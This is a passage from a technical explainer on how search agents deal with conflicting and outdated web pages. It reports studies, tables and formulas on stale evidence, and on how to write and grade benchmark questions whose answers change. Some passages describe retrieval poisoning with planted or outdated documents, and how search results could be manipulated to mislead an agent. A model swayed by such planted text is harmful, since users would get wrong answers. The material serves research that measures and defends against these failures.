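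Logs alone can't show whether a run would have succeeded if the agent had found or opened the right page. So Pagadala and colleagues intervened at each stage, on 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron. In one condition, they put the right page at the top of the first results. In another, they gave the agent the decisive passage before it started. The table shows percentages of runs, without and with the wrong hint.

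| Condition | What happened | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary search | right page appeared in the results | 44 / 44 | 42 / 31 |
| ordinary search | agent opened a decisive page | 24 / 32 | 19 / 8 |
| right page on top | agent opened a decisive page | 40 / 36 | 38 / 46 |
| passage supplied | agent answered correctly | 92 / 84 | 46 / 35 |

Putting the right page at the top of the search results raised accuracy by 22 points for Qwen3.5 and 10 for Nemotron, though Nemotron's gain could be chance. Supplying the passage raised accuracy by 57 points for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron. Much of the problem was therefore that the agents failed to open the right page, even when it was listed first. In a separate test with 100 questions, showing 20 results per search instead of five brought in more of the right pages but changed accuracy by only half a point.

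When Qwen3.5 had the decisive passage and gave a readable answer, it was right in 44 of 46 runs. Nemotron was right in 21 of 26 such runs. But in 19 of its 51 runs, Nemotron kept searching until it reached the 20-round limit and returned nothing, even though it had the passage the whole time. Marking these runs as wrong would mistake a failure to stop searching for poor judgement.

Models were less likely to choose the right answer when an earlier wrong claim sounded more certain. In a test without search, four models received passages that contained the right answer. Nemotron was right 73.2 percent of the time with no hint, 57.2 percent after a confident wrong answer attributed to Nemotron itself, and 40.3 percent after a user insisted on the wrong answer. When a user insisted, gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fell from 94.9 to 82.4 percent, more often because it declined to answer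 than because it gave in. Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma fell by less than four percentage points.

When two runs conflict, the first step is still to check the logs. In the space station example, the run that answered 258 failed to open the page with 279, which was further down its search results. Rerunning the agent with that page's text already in its notes would test how it chooses between the two values. If it then answers 279, it chose correctly once it had both.

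### Planted falsehoods and honest disagreement

Most of these experiments use falsehoods that researchers made up. But misinformation was rare in CONFLICTS, and Yuan and colleagues found many contradictions in unaltered pages.

The main difference is which value has more support. In Synthetic Web, several independent articles supported the true answer and usually only one gave the false one, so an agent could do well by siding with the majority. When a count changes, the majority may be out of date, because old pages accumulate and only a few pages give the new figure at first. An agent that always follows the majority could pass the Synthetic Web test and still give the outdated answer, 258.

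When sources disagree honestly, the difference also tends to have an explanation, such as a date or a different definition. A test that plants a falsehood doesn't reward an agent for reading definitions carefully, because the falsehood directly contradicts the truth and can't be reconciled with it.

The 47-point drop for GPT-5 is better evidence of what someone could do by manipulating search results than of how often an ordinary old page misleads an agent, because an outdated page was not written to mislead anyone about one particular question. The preferences for official sources and for repeated text are more likely to carry over to ordinary searches, because they appeared in tests where neither value was true and the models had no other basis for choosing.

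A tester can get closer to ordinary disagreement between sources by using real, unaltered pages and changing only how they are presented to the agent. For the two space station pages, the tester could do ten runs with 258 on top and ten with 279 on top, then repeat both sets with three copies of the older page from different sites. Source type is harder to test this way, because putting the old figure on NASA's page and the new one on a blog would replace real pages with planted ones.

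## Testing whether an agent notices that a page is out of date

To recognise a stale page, an agent has to work out whether what the page says was still true on the date the user is asking about. The dates on a web page often aren't enough to determine this.

### What the dates on a page mean

Suppose a page about the space station first appeared in 2019. Its owner added the figure of 258 visitors in May 2022 and changed only the menu in June 2026. An agent opens the page in December 2026.

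| Date or period | On this page | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Publication date | 2019 | when the page first appeared |
| Update date | June 2026 | when someone last changed anything on it |
| As-of date | May 2022 | a date on which the figure was right |
| Period of validity | from about May 2022 until the next first-time visitor arrived | how long the figure stayed right |
| Collection date | December 2026 | when the search tool made its copy |

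Whether 258 answers the question depends only on the period in which it was valid, and web pages rarely state that period. An agent can't infer it from the publication date either. *NuggetIndex* (2026) points out that a document from 2018 may state a fact that stays true until 2022, while one from 2023 may discuss events from 2020.

The date a page was collected doesn't affect whether its statements are still true, but it can mislead a model. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested models with two versions of the same Wikipedia page. For example, the August 2024 version of the page on ice hockey player Jordan Harris listed his team as the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the July 2025 version listed the Boston Bruins. The models had to name his team on 16 July 2025. The researchers kept each version's update date and swapped only the collection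 dates, so that either the newer or the older version appeared to have been collected that day.

On 595 pages, five open-weight models were 38 to 51 points less accurate when the older version had the matching collection date, although the right answer was the same either way. On a set of 128 pages, most of the loss remained even when the models were told to ignore collection dates. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost at most 2.3 points on those pages, so the strongest models seem to largely avoid this mistake.

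### Why the newest page doesn't always win

An agent that always trusts the newest page can pick an outdated figure. If a magazine article published this week repeats the 2022 figure of 258, the agent will choose it over the 279 on a page from March 2024. For facts that don't change, such as the day the *Titanic* sailed, a page from 2005 is as good as one from today.

Yadav (2026), in *When Old Facts Return*, measured what happens when an old figure comes back. Yadav, whose company makes memory software for agents, used 130 values that had changed during software fixes. A small model received all the old statements and then all the new ones. With the statements sorted by recency, it answered 51 percent of questions correctly. When the old statements arrived once more, as they would if an agent reread an old file, accuracy fell to 7 percent. (The score was low to begin with partly because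 the sort favoured recent statements about other subjects, and the model attempted only 72 of the 130 questions.)

Yadav's method, which tracks each value separately, fell from 98.5 to 10.8 percent in the same test. Adding a rule that a replaced value never becomes current again brought it back to 97.7 percent. That rule would fail whenever an old value returns, for instance because a project undoes a change.

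If an agent sees value A, then B, then A again, the last A may come from an old file or from a real reversal. A fixed rule based only on the values and their order gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. To tell the cases apart, the agent needs evidence of the change itself, such as a notice that the project went back to A. The space station total is easier because it can't fall, so 258 can't become right again after 279.

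*FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that favouring new pages when nothing has changed can make search rankings worse. It tested several re-rankers, programs that reorder search results before a model reads them, and scored each from 0 to 100 by how close to the top it put the right passages.

| Method | Changing facts | Unchanging facts |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary re-ranker (Qwen3-Reranker-8B) | 62.4 | 60.9 |
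| TempRALM, which adds a score for recency | 77.8 | 40.3 |
| MRAG, another method that takes time into account | 78.4 | 59.2 |
| ordinary re-ranker with an optimised instruction | 79.2 | 59.4 |

TempRALM gained 15 points on changing facts but lost 21 on unchanging ones. The two methods below it in the table gained slightly more on changing facts and lost less than 2 points on unchanging ones, so a re-ranker can use dates without always favouring the newest page.

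An and colleagues also found that when 19 existing re-rankers put wrong passages above the right one, 84 to 98 percent of those passages were outdated. They see this as a bias towards older, more detailed text. But the percentage alone is weak evidence of bias, because it also depends on how many of the 50 wrong passages for each question were outdated.

A tester can find out how heavily a model relies on dates by adding invented ones to otherwise unchanged passages. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) describes a design in which the passage ranked 100th is dated 2025 and each passage above it is dated one year earlier, back to 1926 for the top result. If dates outweigh everything else, the model will almost reverse the ranking.

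### When an old document overturns a right answer

The most direct test of stale evidence starts with questions that a model can already answer. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (September 2026), Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger collected 317 reversals of official guidance or rules: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One legal reversal came in 2024, when the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a decision that had made courts defer to federal agencies for four decades.

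Each reversal comes with a question, the current answer, the answer it replaced, and a document supporting each answer. The documents given to the models are much shorter than web pages and contain little more than a year and a recommendation, taken from a dated official source.

The main measure is the poisoning rate, which is the share of a model's right answers that an outdated document overturns:

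$$P_m = \frac{k_m}{n_m}$$

Here *n<sub>m</sub>* is the number of questions that model *m* answers correctly without any document. The model then answers each of these questions again after seeing an outdated document, and *k<sub>m</sub>* is the number of overturned answers, those that are unclear or no longer match the currently correct answer.

GPT-5.5 answered 83 medical questions correctly on its own. After it saw one outdated document per question, 74 of those answers were no longer correct, a poisoning rate of 89 percent. If the researchers asked it all 87 medical questions, its accuracy fell from 95 percent to at most 15 percent. The poisoning rates were much lower in the other, smaller samples, at 12 of 46 answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy.

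The 89 percent probably overstates how badly GPT-5.5 judges old documents. In their standard prompt, the researchers described the outdated document as the "most current" one and told the model to follow it over prior knowledge. If GPT-5.5 got that prompt, as seems likely, it may have changed many of its answers to obey a misleading instruction.

For two smaller models, Ahmed and colleagues tested the label and the instruction separately on medical questions.

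| Prompt | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| neutral: only the year and the recommendation | 37% | 30% |
| document labelled "most current" | 61% | 34% |
| model told to follow the document | 75% | 66% |
| label and instruction together | 76% | 66% |

The neutral rates best indicate whether a model notices that a page is out of date, and they are still high. Outside medicine, they were 29 to 44 percent for Qwen and 15 to 17 percent for Llama. The researchers conclude that the "most current" label doesn't cause the effect. That fits Llama's results, but the label alone raised Qwen's rate by 24 points.

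The same models used current documents well. When six models were given an up-to-date medical document, they corrected 97 to 100 percent of the answers they had previously failed to get right. They were again instructed to follow the document, so the test doesn't show how readily they would accept a current document under a neutral prompt.

Doubting a document did little to stop the models from answering wrongly. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, although it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When told to follow the outdated documents, it still failed on 35 of 53 questions that it could answer without them. Qwen2.5 7B labelled most outdated recommendations "uncertain", and failed on 36 of 49 questions where it had used that label.

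### One document, two question dates

A model that never trusts documents would have a poisoning rate of zero, but it would also ignore good evidence. Ahmed and colleagues therefore tested whether reliance on a document falls once the document has expired. They took 50 reversals with a known date of change and asked each question twice, with the same document and the same answer options. The stated date of the question was before the change in one version and after it in the other. The measure is

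$$G_m = R_m(\text{valid}) - R_m(\text{expired})$$

where *R<sub>m</sub>* is the share of questions to which model *m* gives the old answer. A perfect model gives it every time while the document is valid and never afterwards, so *G* is 1. A model that gives the old answer 90 percent of the time on both dates has a *G* of 0, and so does one that never gives it. A low score therefore shows that the model isn't adjusting to the date, but not whether it trusts the document too much or too little.

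| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When the prompt gave only dates, the two large models switched from the old answer to the current one on only 6 and 7 of the 50 questions. Once the prompt stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched on all 50 with either the sentence or the table. Llama 3.1 70B switched on 47 with the sentence and all 50 with the table.

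The dates-only prompt didn't include when the guidance stopped being current. If a document was from 2015 and the question was from 2024, a model had to know from its training whether the guidance had changed in between. Once the prompt gave the end date, the model only had to compare two dates, which large models do well. The researchers found support for this explanation: the parts of the models involved in the switch also helped with ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers. A searching agent can look for the end date, and is more likely to find it in an announcement of the change than in another copy of the guidance.

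### When the current page is there too

A real search often returns the current page alongside the old one. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used monthly copies of Wikipedia to build a test of this, with 96,124 questions whose answers had changed. The search engine in the test covered both old and new versions of the articles. The table shows how often its first five results included a document of each kind.

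| Ranking | Current document with the answer | Outdated document |
|---|---|---|
| by relevance | 87% | 88% |
| with a discount for older documents | 70% | 50% |

The discount removed many outdated documents but also reduced the share of current ones it kept by 17 points. The collection contained old versions of every article, so these rates are not an estimate for the open web.

The researchers then gave models the right passage along with others. In the prompt, they included the current date and the date each passage was last changed, and told the model to prefer the newest information. Both conditions below have three passages. Each cell shows the percentage of correct answers, then the percentage of wrong ones. In the remaining cases, the model expressed uncertainty.

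| Model | Right passage and two unhelpful ones | Right passage, one outdated and one unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93 / 4 | 81 / 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89 / 5 | 67 / 19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77 / 4 | 54 / 20 |

One outdated passage reduced accuracy far more than an unhelpful one. The order of the passages also mattered, but the better order differed between models. Given only the current passage and the outdated one, Llama 3.1 70B was correct 90 percent of the time when the current passage came first and 75 percent when it came last. Qwen2.5 7B was correct 42 percent of the time when the current passage came first and 70 percent when it came last.

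*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar swap on 74 questions, each with four short statements. The prompt explained that higher-numbered statements were newer. Replacing one unrelated statement with one that gave the obsolete value cut accuracy from 100 to 45 percent for Qwen2.5 7B and from 100 to 88 percent for the newer Qwen3 14B. In every new error, the model chose the obsolete value.

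The models' prior knowledge may explain part of the harm in both studies. In the four-statement test, the updates were invented and contradicted common knowledge, for example by making Thomas Kyd the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. The changes in HoH were real but happened in 2024, after Llama 3.1's training data ended, so the Llama models may also have learned the old values.

Ahmed and colleagues tried to keep outdated documents away from the model with a re-ranker that gives each document a score:

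$$\text{score} = \frac{c + r}{2} + \frac{b}{10}$$

Here *c* measures how similar the document's meaning is to the question's. The recency term *r* runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. The bonus *b* is 1 if the document has wording about replacing earlier guidance and 0 otherwise. Suppose the newest document has a similarity of 0.7 and the oldest 0.8, and neither gets the bonus. The newest scores 0.35 + 0.50 = 0.85 and the oldest 0.40. If someone has swapped their dates, the scores become 0.35 and 0.90, and the outdated document ranks higher.

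With correct dates, the re-ranker lowered the share of wrong answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o in medicine and law. Without dates, the changes ranged from a 4-point improvement to a slight worsening, and none was statistically significant. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never selected the up-to-date document.

With correct dates, 53 to 61 percent of answers were still wrong. The researchers also call these figures poisoning, but the figures appear to cover all the questions, including those the models couldn't answer without documents, so they are not comparable with the poisoning rates above.

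### Agents that can search again

The main limitation of these experiments is that the models could use only the documents they were given, whereas a web-searching agent that finds a guideline from 2015 can look for a newer one.

*BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested eight models with unlimited search on deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026, after the models' training data ended. For example, the computer scientist Tony Hoare died on 5 March. The direct question was whether he was alive. The indirect request was for veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword, and a model failed if it recommended him. The study kept a request only if the model had recommended the person in all three attempts without search.

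The table gives the percentage of correct responses about deaths for the six models tested with their providers' own search tools, at a high reasoning setting.

| Model | Direct question | Indirect request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5 | 69 |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.5 | 64.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86 | 34.5 |

The median gap was 27.5 points, and 40.5 at a low reasoning setting. The gap was smaller for departures from office, at 15 and 18.7 points, perhaps because models treat officeholders as likely to change.

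Phukan and colleagues repeated the test with a shared search tool so they could see the agents' searches. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and reasoning setting, at least three-quarters of the failures involving deaths came from runs in which no query could have revealed the death. In other runs, the agent looked up the person's recent activities and found pages from before the change, which made the old fact seem current. More reasoning helped almost entirely because the models searched for the change more often.

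The direct questions are closest to a user asking for one value, and most models handled them well. This suggests that the high poisoning rates for supplied documents overstate the risk for an agent that can search, though the models and questions differed. A death is also easy to check because it leads to obituaries and quick corrections to reference pages, whereas there may be no article about the new total when the space station's visitor count rises by two.

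Being able to search again doesn't help if the agent stops too soon. *DRNoise* (2026) gave agents up to 100 rounds for each of 100 tasks whose answers they had to piece together from several records. Adding one document that directly stated a false answer cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 82 to 16 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96 to 26 percent. Agents that adopted the false answer searched less and covered fewer of the records. This test is probably harder than dealing with most stale pages, because no true document stated the answer outright, whereas an updated page usually does.

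A tester can adapt the two-date test for a searching agent by storing all four space station pages and asking for the total as of May 2022 and as of April 2024. If the agent answers 258 in nine of ten runs for May 2022 and in six of ten for April 2024, its *G* is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The tester can then check the logs of the six runs that wrongly gave 258 for April 2024 to see whether the agent had opened the page with 279.

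Even on the live web, an agent that reopens a page may not get its latest version. Chen, Canini and colleagues (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*, 2026) changed pages on their own websites and asked AI search services about them again. OpenAI's service began to give updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's could give outdated ones for a day or more. The services were reusing stored copies of the pages, even for different customers.

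The delay also showed up on public pages with a number that only rises. Google's answers from these pages were almost always current, while OpenAI's were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. These lags rarely matter for the space station total, but they can make a share price too old to use.

If a tester edits a page between runs but keeps the same address, the agent may receive a stored copy of the old version and appear to have ignored the change. Putting each version at a new address avoids this. The tester can check the website's log to see whether the service requested the new version, but the log doesn't record whether the answer relied on it. Even after OpenAI's service had fetched an updated page, about 60 percent of its follow-up answers were still out of date.

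## Writing and grading questions whose answers can change

A benchmark can go out of date just as a web page can. If nobody rechecks the value stored as a reference answer, the grader will mark agents wrong for giving a newer one.

### When the reference answer is wrong

SelfAware, a question set from 2023, still lists China as the world's most populous country, although India has overtaken it. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for outdated answers in five widely used question sets. They selected the questions whose answers can change, found current answers with an automated search, and compared these with the reference answers in July 2025. The share of these questions whose answers no longer matched ranged from 24 percent in Natural Questions to 64 percent in BoolQ, both from 2019.

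The BoolQ figure is probably too high. Its questions have yes-or-no answers, so even random answers would match the references about half the time. Errors in the automated search therefore likely caused some of the mismatches. When annotators checked a sample, about 90 percent of the retrieved answers agreed with the evidence the search had found, but that evidence could have been wrong.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how often an outdated reference costs a model a point:

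$$\text{EMR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i^* \text{ and } \hat{y}_i \neq y_i]$$

EMR stands for evaluation misleading rate. *N* is the number of questions whose answers can change, *ŷ* is the model's answer, *y\** is the current answer and *y* is the stored reference. 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o mini's EMR was 17 to 24 percent across the five sets. These figures may be inflated, because the same model extracted many of the "current" answers from the search results.

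Under the formula, an agent that always gives the current answer loses a point on every question whose reference answer is outdated, so its misleading rate equals the share of outdated references. If 24 percent of the references are outdated, that agent scores 76 percent, and an agent that repeats old pages can score higher.

Newer benchmarks have the same problem. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that came second in a contest based on WebRetriever, a July 2026 benchmark in which agents find values by operating live websites. Han sorted the 100 public tasks by the agent's best result in any run. The agent had answered about 55 correctly, and 16 of the websites were unreachable from Han's network. In 13 tasks, the reference answer was outdated or used a different definition from the agent's answer.

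One difference in definition concerned global warming potential, which compares the heat a gas traps with the heat trapped by the same mass of carbon dioxide. For methane, the factor is about 80 over 20 years but under 30 over 100 years, so a source of methane can have two very different emission totals that are both correct. If the question doesn't state the period, a grader with one total will reject the other.

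Leaving out the unreachable sites and the 13 faulty references would raise the agent's best-case accuracy from about 55 percent to about 77 percent. This estimate is rough because Han's categories overlap and he was judging his own agent's failures. He did not have the references for the contest's hidden tasks, so his audit does not cover them.

Changes to a website can make a whole task unusable. In *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) rechecked 780 tasks from Mind2Web, a set of website tasks released a year earlier, after leaving out tasks that mentioned specific dates or times. They found that 96 (12 percent) had completely expired because the sites had changed. They dropped another 142 because the task was ambiguous or its essential steps were hard to define, so unclear wording may have eliminated more tasks than website changes did.

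The 542 remaining tasks also needed upkeep. Pan and colleagues repaired 18 of them in three months, or about 13 percent a year at that pace. Each repair took roughly half as much human work as preparing the original task. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites a much higher rate of decay for the original Mind2Web, with nearly half of its tasks outdated within two years. The higher figure may include the dated tasks that Pan and colleagues left out.

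### SealQA

Six researchers spent eight months writing the SealQA benchmark (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, *SEALQA*, 2025). Selvam and Ghosh compared search providers on its Seal-Hard set, which has 254 questions, including all 111 from the main set, Seal-0.

The writers had to produce questions that attract misleading results but still have a single answer. One question asks for the most recent award that Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won together for their work on neural networks. Most results mention their 2018 Turing Award because it is the most famous, but the reference answer is the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering. The writers also had to word questions precisely ("on what date" instead of "when") and cite at least one page that supports the answer. If the answer could change, they had to cite a regularly updated source.

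Each question has three labels to help with maintenance:

- how fast its answer changes: never (31 percent of Seal-Hard), over several years (44 percent) or typically within a year (25 percent)
- the year in which the answer last changed
- the date when someone should next review it

The researchers left out questions whose answers change too often to maintain. At least two reviewers and an expert checked each question, but reviewers can still miss problems with definitions. One sample question asks how many offices Google has opened in three regions since the start of 2022. The reference answer, 11, is the net increase from the 23 offices listed then to the 34 listed later. If Google had closed two offices in the meantime, it would have opened 13, and an agent that counted the openings correctly would be marked wrong.

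The researchers revised each Seal-0 question until GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the mini versions of both, and Llama 4 Scout consistently failed it, with and without search. They kept only the questions that every model failed in 10 to 15 attempts. These models score zero on Seal-0 because the researchers chose the questions this way.

Other models from 2025 did better, but their scores were still low. GPT-5 with search reached 43.2 percent on Seal-0. On Seal-Hard, OpenAI's o3 answered 39.2 percent of the never-changing questions correctly and 17.2 percent of the fast-changing ones. Some of that gap could come from reference answers that went out of date before the test, which is most likely for fast-changing questions.

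DeepSeek-R1's score on Seal-Hard fell from 22.4 to 11.0 percent when the researchers added Google results to its prompt. Most of the loss was on questions with stable answers. Its score dropped from 32.9 to 15.2 percent on questions whose answers never change, but rose slightly, from 6.2 to 7.8 percent, on questions whose answers change quickly. The search results seem to have led the model to abandon answers it already knew.

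The questions are hard for people too. Five researchers who had not written any of them answered a sample of 50, with up to 15 minutes per question. They averaged 38.8 percent with ordinary search and 50.4 percent when given five pages, one of which contained the right answer. This suggests the questions need careful reasoning as well as good search, but disputed reference answers would also lower human scores.

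The highest Seal-0 score on recent public leaderboards is 57.4 percent, for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. LLM Stats' *Seal-0* page ranks the model first, and AnotherWrapper (2026) still ranked it first in August 2026. The LLM Stats list covers only six models, so stronger models missing from it may well score higher.

Scores from different sources are also hard to compare. In February 2026, Wizwand's *Agent Capability Evaluation on SEAL 0* listed GPT-5 at 51.4 percent, eight points (nine of 111 questions) above the figure from Pham and colleagues. Different search tools, updated reference answers or chance could each explain the difference.

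### Why selecting for failure hides disagreement

Pham and colleagues describe SealQA as stable from run to run and link this stability to questions that make models fail repeatedly. But a model that fails every time has stable scores even if its wrong answer changes with each run.

The selection also removes questions that a model gets right only some of the time. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* in each run, the question remains in the set after *n* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and two runs get different scores on it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*).

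| Chance of a right answer per run | Chance that two runs score differently | Survives 10 attempts | Survives 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 10% | 60% | 46% |
| 20% | 32% | 11% | 4% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |

A question that a model gets right half the time is the most useful for studying why its runs differ, but it will almost certainly be filtered out. Researchers studying disagreement should run the agent several times on every candidate question and keep those that produce different answers, along with some that produce the same answer each time for comparison.

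The stability may not extend to models that weren't used to select the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 5.4 percent of Seal-0 correctly in a single attempt, or 6 of the 111 questions. With five attempts at each question, it answered 16.2 percent, or 18 questions, correctly at least once. So it probably got most of those 18 questions right in some runs and wrong in others.

Selecting for failure can also concentrate faulty references. If the reference is wrong, a model that answers correctly will fail every time, and the question will survive. In a hypothetical pool where 5 percent of references are wrong, suppose all of those questions survive but only 30 percent of the sound ones do. The share of wrong references among the survivors is then

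$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.30} \approx 0.15$$

or three times the original share. Careful human review, such as Pham and colleagues carried out, can reduce this. It works best after the selection, when the wrong references make up a larger part of what is left.

### Writing a sound item

An item is a question together with everything needed to grade it. These six steps prevent most of the problems above:

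1. Fix the date, unit and definition in the question, and the place if it matters.
2. Save a dated copy of the page that supports the reference answer.
3. List the acceptable alternatives and the known wrong values, with a reason for each.
4. Set a tolerance that suits the quantity.
5. Set an expiry date, after which nobody uses the item until someone has checked it.
6. Grade the value and its stated date separately.

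The date in a question can be updated each time the test runs. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, audited the 643 tasks of WebVoyager, a benchmark on live websites, and found more than 75 with fixed dates, many already past. A task that asks for a hotel in January 2024, for example, can no longer be completed. Other researchers had moved such dates forward in different ways, often without saying how, so their scores were hard to compare. Akkil and colleagues replaced the dates with a formula, such as 20 days after the run, which the test software fills in each time. They also changed "open now" to "open at 10.00AM", because "now" depends on when and where the agent runs.

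A question about a past date, such as the space station total as of May 2022, has an answer that is less likely to change. But newer models may have learned that answer in training, so LiveBrowseComp used only recent facts.

Han recommends storing a timestamped screenshot as evidence. If an agent later gives a different value, a reviewer can see whether the page changed or the original reference was wrong.

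Listing acceptable alternative answers in advance avoids disputes over grading after the test. *Bathys* (2026), which evaluates a search agent on Seal-0 and other benchmarks, has an appendix that documents variants of reference answers and one possibly ambiguous question. Listing known wrong values is just as useful, because graders can then distinguish an agent that gave an old count from one that misread a number.

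The right tolerance depends on the quantity. Han accepted numbers within 0.5 percent of the reference, which is reasonable for an emissions total but not for a count of people.

The space station question could become this item:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | What is the latest exact number of individuals who have visited the International Space Station, according to NASA, as of [date of the run]? |
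| Reference answer | 292 |
| As-of date of the value | probably summer 2025 |
| Evidence | saved copy and screenshot of the NASA page, with the time of capture |
| Also acceptable | "292 people from 26 countries" |
| Known wrong values | 279 and 280 (older NASA counts), 290 (count in a November 2025 news story), 403 (flights, not people) |
| Tolerance | none |
| Expiry | one month after the last check, or when the next crew arrives, whichever comes first |

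The words "according to NASA" matter because the true total is probably at least 294. Without them, a grader would have to choose between the best official figure and a more accurate estimate. The word "exact" rules out answers such as "over 280".

### Two rules, opposite verdicts

Suppose instead that someone wrote the item in March 2024, stored 279 as the reference and never checked it again. In December 2026, five runs give five different replies. One grading rule compares the number in each reply with the stored reference, and the other compares it with NASA's latest exact count on the day of the run. The last column shows a separate grade for the date, based on whether the number was right on the date the reply gives.

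| Reply | Matches the stored 279 | Matches NASA's latest count | Right for its stated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 279 | yes | no | no date given |
| 279, as of March 2024 | yes | no | yes |
| 292 | no | yes | no date given |
| 292, as of summer 2025 | no | yes | probably |
| 292, as of December 2026 | no | yes | probably not |

The two rules give every reply opposite grades, so an agent that always found the latest count would score zero under one and 100 percent under the other.

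The date column adds information that neither rule captures. "279, as of March 2024" is true, and the date shows readers that it is old. "292, as of December 2026" gives the number NASA last published but wrongly presents it as current, since more first-time visitors have arrived. If only the number is scored, an agent gains nothing from reporting dates honestly.

Graders also need a rule for replies that mention several values. SealQA's grading instructions accept a hedged answer if it includes the reference answer and contains nothing incorrect or contradictory. A reply such as "292, though an older NASA page says 279" should pass, because it presents the older figure as old. A grader might still reject it for containing two numbers, so the item's list of known wrong values can include a note that replies may mention an old count if they label it as old.

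Checking an automatic grader against human raters doesn't solve the problem of outdated reference answers. In Pham and colleagues' test on 100 answers, the grader, GPT-4o mini, agreed with human raters 98 percent of the time, which shows that it applied the references much as people would. If a reference is out of date, such a grader will reliably mark the right answer wrong.

### Grading against live pages

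Some tasks have too many possible answers to list in advance. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) has 130 tasks that require long searches, including one to furnish a room from IKEA's website within a budget. Different selections can meet the requirements, and products and prices change. *Mind2Web 2* therefore stores the requirements instead of the answers, and has a grading program for each task that checks the agent's claims against the web pages it cites.

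Each program breaks its task into a tree of small checks, with 50 nodes on average and 603 in the largest. At the ends of the branches, a language model makes simple yes-or-no judgements, such as whether the cited page shows the stated price. Some checks are critical, which means that failing one fails the whole branch above it. The score of a node *v* is

$$s(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any critical check below it scores less than 1} \\ \text{average of the non-critical checks} & \text{if all critical checks pass and there are others} \\ 1 & \text{if there are only critical checks and all pass} \end{cases}$$

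If three of five pieces of furniture meet the requirements and the total is within budget, the score is 0.6. If the total is over budget, and the budget is a critical check, the score is 0.

To test the grading program, a person repeated 720 of its yes-or-no judgements from 15 tasks and disagreed with 35. A second review found that the person had been wrong in 27 cases and the program in seven. In four of the seven, the evidence was in a collapsed part of the page that the program couldn't see. On this basis, the researchers report that the program was 99 percent accurate.

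In the remaining case, an agent answered 2016 and cited two conflicting pages, one with 2016 and the other with 2017. The program accepted the answer because it requires only one valid supporting source. The researchers didn't count this case as an error, but it shows that the method is weak when sources conflict. An agent that answers "258" and cites the space station page from May 2022 would pass a check that tests only whether the page supports the number.

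A critical check for the as-of date would catch this if the page states a date. But a cited page can't rule out a newer count elsewhere. To do that, the grader has to search for one or compare the answer with a recently checked reference.

The method tests whether agents can get current information. Of the 130 tasks, 57 explicitly depend on the current date or on details such as prices. Most of the 2025 systems did worse on these than on the rest, but people and OpenAI's Operator, which controls a web browser, did about as well or better.

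Live grading also takes a lot of work. Writing the tasks and grading programs took more than 1,000 hours. The score can change with the day of grading, as EverydayBench showed, so the grader should run soon after the agent finishes and save a copy of each cited page when checking it.

For a single number such as the space station total, a stored reference with a short expiry date takes less work and can catch an outdated value that has a valid citation. A live check of the cited page is still useful because, if the page shows a newer number than the reference, the tester can review the item before marking the agent wrong.

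## Reducing wrong choices and reporting what remains uncertain

An agent can make mistakes when it ranks pages, reads them, chooses a value or writes its answer, and researchers have tried remedies at each stage. A date-aware re-ranker acts before the agent reads anything, and helps only if the pages' dates are right.

### Labelling sources while reading

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained four open-weight models to write down what each document contributes before they answer. The model works through three steps:

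1. It labels each document as supporting an answer, partly supporting one or irrelevant, and notes the key fact and the type of source.
2. It assigns the whole set to one of the five CONFLICTS categories.
3. It answers with citations, or declines if the documents don't support an answer.

A good record for the four space station pages in April 2024 would include each figure with its date, the label "outdated information" for the set, and the answer, 279.

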